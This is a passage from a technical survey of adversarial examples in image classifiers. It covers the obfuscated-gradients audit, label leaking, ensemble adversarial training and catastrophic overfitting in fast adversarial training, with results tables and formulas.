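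A natural reply is that the detector needed high-confidence examples in its training data. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested this. They varied $\kappa$, the lead that the Carlini–Wagner attack requires for the wrong class, and measured the share of adversarial CIFAR-10 images that the detector caught:

| Attack confidence $\kappa$ | Detector trained on the same $\kappa$ | Detector trained on a mixture |
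|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.17% | 44.58% |
| 10 | 65.35% | 43.05% |
| 20 | 43.18% | 42.67% |
| 40 | 40.38% | 41.65% |

When trained on matching examples, the detector caught more than the 3% it caught in the audit, but it still missed more than half of the high-confidence attacks. A real defender wouldn't know $\kappa$ in advance. Training on a mixture, the obvious solution, made detection much worse at low confidence and barely changed it at high confidence.

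Lu and colleagues also used EAD, an attack that favors changes with a small L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), to build examples on a different network. On MNIST at $\kappa = 40$, the detector caught 31% of them. About 68% of the images both passed the detector and fooled the classifier.

Including LID in the audit was debatable. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defense. The final version of the LID paper also limits its claim to low-confidence attacks and leaves the effect of attack confidence to future work. But the first version had presented the failed evasion attempt as evidence of robustness, so it was reasonable to test the detector as a defense.

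### The two defenses that held

Under the audit's attacks, Madry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, which did not contradict their claims. They had also tested their defense for all the signs of masking that the audit lists.

Athalye and colleagues note that earlier work had found adversarial training difficult at the scale of ImageNet, and that training only on L-infinity perturbations gives limited protection against perturbations under other norms. Later attacks have lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks only a little. AutoAttack left a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training at about 44% accuracy.

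Cascade adversarial training, which Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay proposed in 2018, is related to this method but takes less computation. The defender trains a first network, builds adversarial examples on it with an iterative attack, and adds them to the training data for a second network. While training the second network, the defender uses only single-step attacks to generate new examples. An extra term in the loss keeps the logits for a clean image close to those for its adversarial version.

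Cascade adversarial training had 15% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015 according to the audit's table, or 16% according to its text. Madry and colleagues' method kept more than 70% at the same budget. The claims made for cascade adversarial training held up only because they were modest. Its designers had already run the Carlini–Wagner attack properly and reported the poor result.

The evidence that cascade training doesn't mask its gradients is also limited. Athalye and colleagues failed to lower the claimed figure, but they report no separate tests for masking.

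### What the original evaluations had done wrong

Athalye and colleagues point out in their slides that most of the defense papers devoted about half their space to evaluation. The main problem was that the designers of the broken defenses took the failure of a particular attack as evidence that no attack would work.

Some teams never attacked their complete defense. Guo and colleagues considered only an attacker who didn't know about their image transformations, and the PixelDefend and random resizing papers dismissed stronger attacks as impractical. All three teams assumed that what made one method of attack difficult would limit every attacker.

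The original evaluations of thermometer encoding, activation pruning, Defense-GAN and the LID detector attacked the full system, but with an unreliable gradient. Their results often contained one of the five warning signs.

The audit's account of one evaluation is questionable. Athalye and colleagues write that activation pruning was tested with only a single gradient step, but the paper introducing the defense also reports the short iterative attack described earlier. That attack may have been added to the paper after they read it.

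Athalye and colleagues draw several rules from these mistakes. A threat model should at least let the attacker query the network and know its architecture and training algorithm. It should not impose an artificial limit on computation, such as a few thousand attack iterations. A model is not more robust just because fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one.

A claim should also be specific enough for someone else to test. The audit's example is 90% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Testing such a claim requires a complete description of the defense, including every setting, and is much easier with the code and trained model. At the time of the audit, only four of the nine defenses had a complete code release.

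Finally, designers should try an adaptive attack, one built for the finished defense by someone who knows how it works. If they change the defense in response, they need a new attack that accounts for the change. Athalye and colleagues compare this last attack to a test set, which a researcher shouldn't use while still adjusting a model.

### Objections to the terms and the count

In their paper, Athalye and colleagues limit the term "obfuscated gradients" to gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. This answers the objection that the term is just a new name for gradient masking better than the argument in their slides. There, they argue that if it were just gradient masking, seven of nine ICLR defenses would not have relied on it. That argument is weak because researchers can repeat a known mistake without recognizing it.

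Another objection is that the audit broke some defenses one part at a time when their designers had meant the parts to work together. Athalye and colleagues concede this in the slides. They reply that combining weak defenses usually doesn't produce a strong one, unless there is reason to think that each part covers another's weakness. They also admit that they usually didn't test the defenses in combination with adversarial training, so the evidence doesn't show that those combinations "fell completely."

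The count also depends on whether LID is included. Without it, six of eight defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, and attacks completely defeated five of those six, so the main finding would hardly change. But all of these papers come from one conference in one year, so the proportion can't be taken as the rate for defenses in general.

### The designers' replies and a correction

Athalye and colleagues say they showed their results to the defenses' designers. In the paper, they thank designers of five of the seven broken defenses for discussions, but not those of activation pruning or Defense-GAN.

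In 2020, Guneet Dhillon, the lead designer of stochastic activation pruning, and Nicholas Carlini, one of the auditors, published the most detailed correction to the audit. They found that it had tested a weakened version of the defense. The real defense averages its output over many random passes, but Carlini's re-implementation used only one. A single pass is noisier, so to keep clean accuracy at about 83%, he had to double the number of random draws that determine which units stay active.

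With more draws, fewer units are switched off. If all the units in a wide layer were equally active, making as many draws as there are units would leave about 37% unpicked. Doubling the draws would reduce this to about 14%, so the network would behave much more like an undefended one.

Dhillon and Carlini restored the original number of draws and averaged 100 passes. The audit's attack then reached its target class less than half the time on CIFAR-10, even after more than 10,000 iterations. Examples built on the undefended network reached it 70% of the time, which again suggested masking. This led them to the BPDA attack, which keeps the pruning in the forward pass but omits it from the backward pass, and that attack broke the correct version.

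The audit's conclusion about the defense therefore still held, although its original evidence was invalid. Carlini accepted sole responsibility for the error. He and Dhillon write that needing a different setting from the one in the original paper should have revealed the error at the time. They found it only because both teams had released their code.

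## Label leaking and false robustness from single-step adversarial training

Seven of the defenses in the 2018 audit masked their gradients because of how they were designed. Adversarial training can also mask gradients unintentionally, particularly when it builds each training example with a single gradient step.

Researchers use single-step training because it takes less computation. FGSM needs one extra forward and backward pass per training image, while ten-step PGD needs ten.

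### Higher accuracy under attack than without it

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They trained the classifier Inception v3 on batches of 32 images and replaced 16 in each batch with adversarial versions. They drew the size of each perturbation at random, up to 16 brightness levels, because a network trained at one fixed size became robust only at that size.

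They trained one network on FGSM examples and another on a variant that doesn't use the correct label. The variant takes one step towards the class that the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

These are the accuracies when they tested each network with the attack it had trained on:

| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
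|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network trained on FGSM was up to 12 percentage points more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. It misclassified 23.4% of the clean images, so at the largest gap the attack must have corrected at least half of those errors.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. They define an image's label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. Their explanation is that FGSM changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the true label, so the network can learn to identify the label from the change.

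A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two classes, and its FGSM perturbations always add or subtract the same pattern. Let $u$ be the amount of the pattern in the image, with 0 for a clean image and −1 or 1 when the attack uses its full budget. The network answers class 1 if the following score is positive, and class 2 otherwise:

$$s(u) = c + u - 4u^3$$

Here $c$ is the score of the clean image. The score rises with $u$ near $u = 0$, so FGSM attacks an image of class 1 by moving to $u = -1$. But the cubic term reverses the effect at that distance, and the score there is $c + 3$. FGSM moves an image of class 2 to $u = 1$, where the score is $c - 3$, so the attack pushes every image towards its correct label.

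The network misclassifies a clean image of class 1 with $c = -1$. FGSM with the true label raises the score to 2, so the network classifies the image correctly. FGSM with the predicted label, class 2, moves to $u = 1$ and lowers the score to −4, so the network still misclassifies it. The perturbation computed from the true label has therefore leaked that label to the network. Another image of class 1, with $c = 1$, has a score of 4 under FGSM, but the opposite perturbation would lower its score to −2. On these two images, the network has 50% clean accuracy, 100% accuracy under FGSM with the true label and 0% under the best attack.

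He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, directly tested whether perturbations encode the labels used to compute them. They used CIFAR-10 networks that had suddenly lost their resistance to PGD during FGSM training. For each image, they picked a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation as if it were correct, and checked whether the network then predicted that label. A network that ignored the perturbation would predict it about 10% of the time. The rate was about 40% for a network trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and over 90% for one trained with 16/255.

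In a network trained at 8/255, one of the 64 channels in the first layer accounted for most of the label leaking. When He and colleagues removed it, accuracy under FGSM fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. These networks are extreme cases, but they confirm that a network can learn to recover a label from its own gradient.

### Attacking without the true label

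Kurakin and colleagues recommend against testing robustness with FGSM or other single-step attacks that use the true label. The simplest replacement is FGSM with the network's own predicted label. For training, they had the best results with steps towards the least likely class or a random one. Training on FGSM with predicted labels gave almost no protection. At ε = 16, a network trained this way had 40.0% accuracy under ordinary FGSM, compared with 36.7% for a network without adversarial training.

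*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) rejects the advice on training and uses FGSM, arguing that training needs strong attacks and that FGSM does more damage than the other two. The ImageNet results don't support this ranking. At ε = 8, undefended networks kept 37.9% accuracy under FGSM and 27.2% under the least-likely-class attack, though the figures come from different training runs. An attack's strength against an undefended network is also little guide to what a network will learn from training on it.

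Generating adversarial training examples without the true label doesn't always prevent label leaking. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on least-likely-class examples only. Its accuracy was 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16 brightness levels, but 9.2% under an iterative attack at ε = 4.

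Na and colleagues offer a different explanation based on the shape of the loss surface. For perturbations of 1 to 3 brightness levels, they found a slightly negative correlation between the gradient at each clean image and the gradient at its FGSM example, so moving further in the original direction lowers the loss again. This explains why accuracy can rise with ε. It doesn't fully explain why accuracy can be higher than on clean images, because the loss would have to fall by more than it first rose. The two explanations are compatible, and the example above fits both, since its score reverses direction and its perturbation reveals the label.

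Label leaking can also be hard to see. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 and found that it leaked the labels of 79 out of 10,000 images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed, because FGSM still caused more errors than it corrected. Accuracy under attack also can't rise above clean accuracy if the evaluator counts every image misclassified before the attack as a failure, even though the attack is just as weak.

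### What iterative attacks found

Kurakin and colleagues also ran iterative attacks on a network trained on least-likely-class examples, so its training never used the true label to build an attack. Each step changed a pixel by one brightness level, with up to 20 steps. The single-step figures in this table come from a slightly later stage of training than the iterative ones:

| Attack at ε = 16 | Adversarially trained | Undefended |
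|---|---|---|
| One step, least-likely class | 73.9% | 29.5% |
| Iterative, least-likely class | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Iterative FGSM | 23.2% | 25.9% |

Adversarial training added 44 points of accuracy under the single-step attack but less than one point under its iterative version. The adversarially trained network had only 29.1% accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack, even at ε = 2.

The last row isn't evidence of robustness, because iterative FGSM must have become stuck on many images. It left the undefended network with about 26% accuracy, although the other iterative attack fooled that network on more than 99% of images.

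Kurakin and colleagues thought that the poor transfer of iterative examples offered some protection. Between two undefended copies of Inception v3, 13% of the iterative least-likely-class examples that fooled one copy also fooled the other, compared with 56% for FGSM. They reasoned that an attacker without access to the network would have to use single-step attacks, which the adversarially trained network resisted.

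### Two ways to minimize the single-step loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this reasoning was wrong. Single-step training replaces the worst perturbation in the adversarial training objective with the FGSM one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \big[ L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \big]$$

A sufficiently flexible network can minimize this in two very different ways. If it is really robust, no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss:

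$$L(\theta^*, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

Alternatively, the FGSM example has a low loss only because FGSM has become a poor attack on this network:

$$L(\theta^*, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta^*, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. Once the loss surface bends so that the single step lands on a harmless point, the training loss is low, just as it would be if the network were robust, so nothing in the objective pushes the network to change back. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD early in training, and that a gap between the two appears later.

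To find out which minimum the ImageNet network had reached, Tramèr and colleagues compared it with an ordinary Inception v3 on 1,000 test images:

| Measurement | Ordinary | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step loss as a share of the loss from an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of single-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 |

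If both attacks moved every pixel by the full budget, a similarity of 0.13 would mean that they agreed on the direction for about 56% of the pixel values. At 0.02, they would agree on 51%, hardly better than chance. The gradient pointed the wrong way, and plots of the loss showed sharp bends close to the image. The loss had not become too flat to follow, since the gradient norm was larger.

Transfer attacks confirmed that the robustness was false. The adversarially trained network's error was 22.0% on clean images and 26.6% under the white-box single-step attack at ε = 16/256. Adversarial examples made on an undefended Inception v4 raised the error to 36.3%, an increase over the clean error about three times as large as the white-box attack caused.

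Adversarial examples generated from the trained network were also weak against other networks. They caused 36.4% error on the ordinary Inception v3, compared with 43.8% for examples generated from Inception v4. If the network had merely learned to resist its own perturbations, those perturbations should still have worked well on other networks.

This network was trained on steps towards the least likely class, so avoiding the true label did not prevent masking. Tramèr and colleagues also found masking on MNIST, where they used predicted labels to avoid leaking. One network had 3.7% error under white-box FGSM and 29.3% on transferred examples. A network that dropped a random fifth of the input pixels during training was an exception. Its error was 11.6% under the white-box attack and at most 8.9% on transferred examples, probably because the random changes made its training examples more varied.

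### A random first step

If the gradient is misleading only close to the image, an attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues' attack, R+FGSM, spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha \, \text{sign}(n), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

where $n$ is random noise. The attack still needs only one gradient.

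In the two-class example, suppose the random step moves the image with $c = 1$ to $u = 0.5$ or $u = -0.5$. The slope of the score is −2 at both points, so the attacker lowers the score by adding 0.5. This moves the image from 0.5 to $u = 1$, where the network is wrong, or from −0.5 back to the clean image. The attack succeeds half the time, whereas plain FGSM never does.

On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues used the least-likely-class version with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$. These are the error rates at ε = 16/256:

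| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v3, adversarially trained | Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 21.4% |
| Random step, then gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 41.6% |

With half the budget in each step, a pixel moves by the full ε if the random and gradient signs agree, and returns to its original value if they don't. About half the pixels therefore end up unchanged. If the loss were linear, this attack would be about half as strong as the plain single-step attack, but it caused more than twice as many errors in the adversarially trained Inception v3.

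For that network, starting the attack with a random step worked even better than starting with a gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that its local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. This doesn't hold for the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step.

Adding a random step before FGSM (R+FGSM) tests for masking with little compute, but training on R+FGSM doesn't reliably prevent masking. An MNIST network trained this way had over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. According to *Make Some Noise* (2022), later researchers had more success combining a random step with FGSM in training.

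### Training on other networks' perturbations

The degenerate minimum exists because the network's weights, $\theta$, determine both the prediction and the attack. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed as a remedy, takes some of the training perturbations from other networks that have already finished training. If $\phi$ stands for the fixed weights of such a network, the loss on one of its examples is

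$$L\Big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\phi, x, y)\big),\; y\Big)$$

Changing $\theta$ does not affect this perturbation, so the network can lower the loss only by classifying the example correctly. However, the method also uses the current network as a source, so some perturbations still depend on $\theta$. With two fixed networks, a third of the batches contain the current network's own perturbations, and with three, a quarter do.

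Tramèr and colleagues tested both versions with the least-likely-class attack and with 20 transfer attacks, built on three undefended networks that they had not used in training. The transfer column shows the error under the most successful of the 20:

| Training of Inception v3 | Clean error | White-box, one step | Worst transfer attack | Share of iterative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 7% |
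| Ensemble, two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 13% |
| Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 18% |

After ensemble training, a single step reaches almost as large a share of the iterative attack's loss as it does on an ordinary network, and two gradient steps again beat the random-step attack. The white-box attack therefore works better because the gradient is less misleading, although the white-box column alone would suggest that the network became less robust.

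Ensemble training reduced masking, but it didn't produce white-box robustness. Tramèr and colleagues state that iterative and random-step attacks still caused error rates similar to those of models trained with single-step training. In a CIFAR-10 test by Na and colleagues, ensemble training raised accuracy under an iterative attack at ε = 4 from 9.2% to only 21.1%.

Its main claim was resistance to transfer attacks, and an Inception ResNet v2 trained this way came first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 defense competition. Stronger transfer attacks soon weakened the claim. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running total of past gradients to an iterative attack, which kept its direction steadier from step to step. They attacked six networks at once by averaging their logits, then tested the examples on a seventh. When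 the seventh was one of three ensemble-trained networks, these were the success rates at ε = 16, on images that all seven networks had classified correctly:

| Held-out network | Iterative attack | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two fixed networks | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception v3, three fixed networks | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 9.9% | 23.3% |

In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, the strongest transfer attack had fooled these networks on roughly 9% to 14% of the images they normally got right. Momentum explains only part of the increase, because the six source networks also included the other two ensemble-trained networks.

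The choice of source network can greatly affect measured accuracy. Na and colleagues' ensemble-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 77.9% of iterative examples at ε = 16 when they came from an undefended network, but only 55.8% when they came from a second ensemble-trained network. Tramèr and colleagues had reported that examples from one of their ensemble-trained networks did not threaten another, so the effect may depend on the dataset or the attack. An evaluator can check for it by training a second copy of the defense from a different random start and generating examples from that copy.

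Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, noticed that defended networks often rely on different parts of an image than undefended ones do. They therefore optimized each perturbation to work on many slightly shifted copies of the image, and blurred the gradient to approximate this. Using only transferred examples, their best attack fooled eight ImageNet defenses 82% of the time on average. Three of the eight were ensemble-trained networks, and the attack must have fooled those at least 52% of the time on average, even if it always fooled the other five.

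## Catastrophic overfitting: how to detect and prevent it

Single-step adversarial training can work for many epochs (passes through the training data) before the network loses nearly all its robustness within a single epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is Better than Free*. The network reaches the degenerate minimum described earlier, where FGSM no longer finds the adversarial examples that PGD finds.

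### The collapse in a training log

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. The collapse came around epoch 23:

| Measurement on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

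Gradient alignment is the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. Until the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. A developer who logged only FGSM accuracy would have seen that accuracy double.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse at finer intervals, with the same type of network, dataset and budget. It came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. In a run with frequent checkpoints, it took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. In another measurement, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

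The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. This warning lasted less than an epoch, so it is easy to miss if you log only once per epoch.

A weak version of PGD can also miss the collapse. As accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed, accuracy against three-step PGD with a step size of 2/255 rose to 86%. The three-step attack was weak partly because it could move a pixel at most 6/255 from its starting value, but mainly because the gradient was misleading.

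### Fast training with a random start

Wong and colleagues wanted to make adversarial training about as fast as ordinary training. Their method picks a random starting point $\eta$ anywhere in the allowed region, takes one gradient step and clips the result:

$$\delta = \text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

"Fast is better than free: Revisiting adversarial training" recommends a step size of $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ with a uniform random start. R+FGSM moves each pixel up or down at random by exactly ε/2, then takes a gradient step of ε/2. Over ten MNIST runs, R+FGSM training gave an average PGD accuracy of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Training with a uniform random start and a full step of ε gave 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

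On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the starting point and step size decided whether training collapsed:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
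| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The method reached 45% accuracy under PGD in about 6 minutes on one GPU, compared with 83 hours for Madry and colleagues' original code. Most of that speedup came from changes other than the single step, since seven-step PGD took only 17 minutes with the same learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. The original code also used a different network. On ImageNet at 2/255, Wong and colleagues reached 43% in 12 hours. The "free" method, which uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation, took 52 hours.

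They also ran an exact verifier on small MNIST networks. It proved that the FGSM-trained network correctly classified every point within ε = 0.1 of the original for 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for the PGD-trained network. Gradient masking can't inflate verified accuracy, so single-step training can produce real robustness. But they had trained the networks at ε = 0.3, where verification took too long to run.

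To detect catastrophic overfitting, Wong and colleagues run five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stop training if accuracy on the attacked images suddenly drops. As the table shows, this preserves some robustness but can lower clean accuracy by 14 points, because training ends too soon.

### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start works by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never sees smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD examples in which every pixel moved by the full ε. Accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this kind of variety isn't necessary.

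They argue instead that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. Some pixels start on the far side of the original value and don't reach the edge of the allowed region. The root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

In FGSM training with a random start, a step size of $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$ gives perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about $0.89\varepsilon$ per coordinate, or about 7/255 when $\varepsilon$ is 8/255. With $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$ the size is exactly $\varepsilon$, so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation, and training collapsed at that setting. Shorter perturbations help because FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which is more accurate over short distances.

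If that is right, a shorter step should work without a random start. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. With a full step of 8/255, it reached only 36.35%. All three figures are for training with early stopping.

On CIFAR-10, training worked up to a perturbation budget of 6/255 without the random start and only up to 9/255 with it. At 10/255, accuracy was zero again.

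### Gradient alignment and GradAlign

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measure gradient alignment as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ is a random point in the region. The value is 1 for a linear loss. Randomly initialized networks start with high alignment, which explains why FGSM training works at first.

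The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at ε = 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

A filter's output affects the gradient only in the image patches where the following ReLU unit is active. Suppose a filter is active in 4 of 100 patches in the clean image and in 50 after noise is added, with 2 patches in common. If all patches have equal weight, the cosine similarity of the two gradients is

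$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{4 \times 50}} \approx 0.14$$

Noise too faint to matter to a person can change the gradient almost completely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters in deep networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, the GradAlign paper used a regularization weight of λ = 0.2 for a perturbation budget of 8/255 and λ = 2 for 16/255. At the larger budget, some runs still showed catastrophic overfitting when λ was too small. GradAlign makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM because it has to differentiate the input gradients with respect to the weights.

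### Competing explanations

GradAlign prevents the collapse by keeping the gradients aligned, which is strong evidence that a bent loss surface is part of the problem. This result doesn't explain why training bends the surface or why FGSM accuracy rises so far. The self-fitting explanation described earlier addresses the rise in accuracy, since He and colleagues found that a collapsed network gets the label from the perturbation itself.

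*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, comparing the FGSM perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a network output a particular label. Self-fitting describes the collapsed network well, but it is less clear that self-fitting starts the collapse.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) looks for the onset of catastrophic overfitting in "abnormal" adversarial examples, whose loss falls when the attack tries to raise it. A few appear before robustness collapses, so they are a plausible early symptom. The proposed remedy penalizes changes in these examples.

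According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the network loses features that several classes share. The evidence is that a measure of shared features falls sharply after the collapse. This loss could just as well be a consequence of the collapse as its cause, because a network that can infer the label from the perturbation no longer needs those features.

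To study why training doesn't reverse the collapse, Pan evaluated networks at points on the line between the current weights and a running average of past weights. On lines that ended after the collapse, PGD accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss.

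The change in the loss is larger than 7.5% suggests. Pan smoothed the labels so heavily that even perfect predictions have a loss of about 1.44 under the usual formula. Guessing evenly among ten classes gives 2.30, so a 7.5% change covers between an eighth and a fifth of the range between those values. Still, the loss was no lower after the collapse than before, so the weights hadn't moved to a better solution to the training problem.

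These explanations mostly describe different parts of the same event. The loss surface becomes more curved, FGSM starts to produce harmless or even helpful perturbations, and minimizing the training loss does little to reverse the change.

### Remedies at 8/255

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than 20 methods with the same network, schedule and data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 and 100 epochs:

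| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 |

ELLE encourages a locally linear loss, LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalizes differences between outputs for clean and adversarial images. LIET's result is consistent with the self-fitting explanation, though Pan helped develop both LIET and the benchmark.

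N-FGSM, the method introduced in *Make Some Noise*, offers the best value among the simpler remedies. It comes within 0.3 points of GradAlign in about a third of the time. It adds stronger noise than the earlier methods, treats the noisy image as the starting point and doesn't clip the result:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \eta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)$$

The *n fgsm* code from de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) includes an example for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with a step of 8/255 and a noise setting of 2, apparently in multiples of ε. If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, the root-mean-square perturbation is about 1.5ε, larger than the ε used by plain FGSM, which collapses. Keeping the perturbation short therefore can't be the only way to prevent the collapse, although a shorter perturbation may still explain why the original random start helped.

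Some collapses don't show up in the benchmark, because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. Plain FGSM scores 37.28% in their table, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0.02% at the end of training. ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Its average accuracy under 50-step PGD was still 47.19%, so choosing checkpoints by PGD accuracy doesn't reliably exclude masked networks.

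How well some remedies work also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, NuAT scored only 14.41%, while LIET scored 26.64% and PGD with weight averaging scored 26.90%. N-AAER, which combines the penalty on abnormal examples with noise, did slightly worse than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, and its results varied widely on Tiny-ImageNet. *SORA* (2026) describes another family of remedies that adjusts the attack's step size during training, in one case separately for each image.

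A developer can also begin with FGSM and switch to PGD when a validation check fails. The earlier the switch, the less time this saves. At the benchmark's speeds, a run that switches at epoch 20 of 100 would take about 86% as long as one that uses PGD throughout. Returning to FGSM after a few epochs would save more time but risk another collapse.

Pan's own remedy resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy drops. Combined with a method related to NuAT, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack in about 63 minutes. Two of four runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. But the reset was triggered in only one of the four guarded runs, so it can't explain why the other run that had collapsed without resets now survived. Pan also acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The best evidence is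 that, in a repeated test, the run that needed resets survived with a timely reset but collapsed when the reset came one epoch later.

### Larger budgets and multi-step training

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared methods at two budgets, without early stopping. These are average CIFAR-10 accuracies under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts:

| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
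| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| "Free" training | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a curvature penalty | 47.25% | 25.38% |
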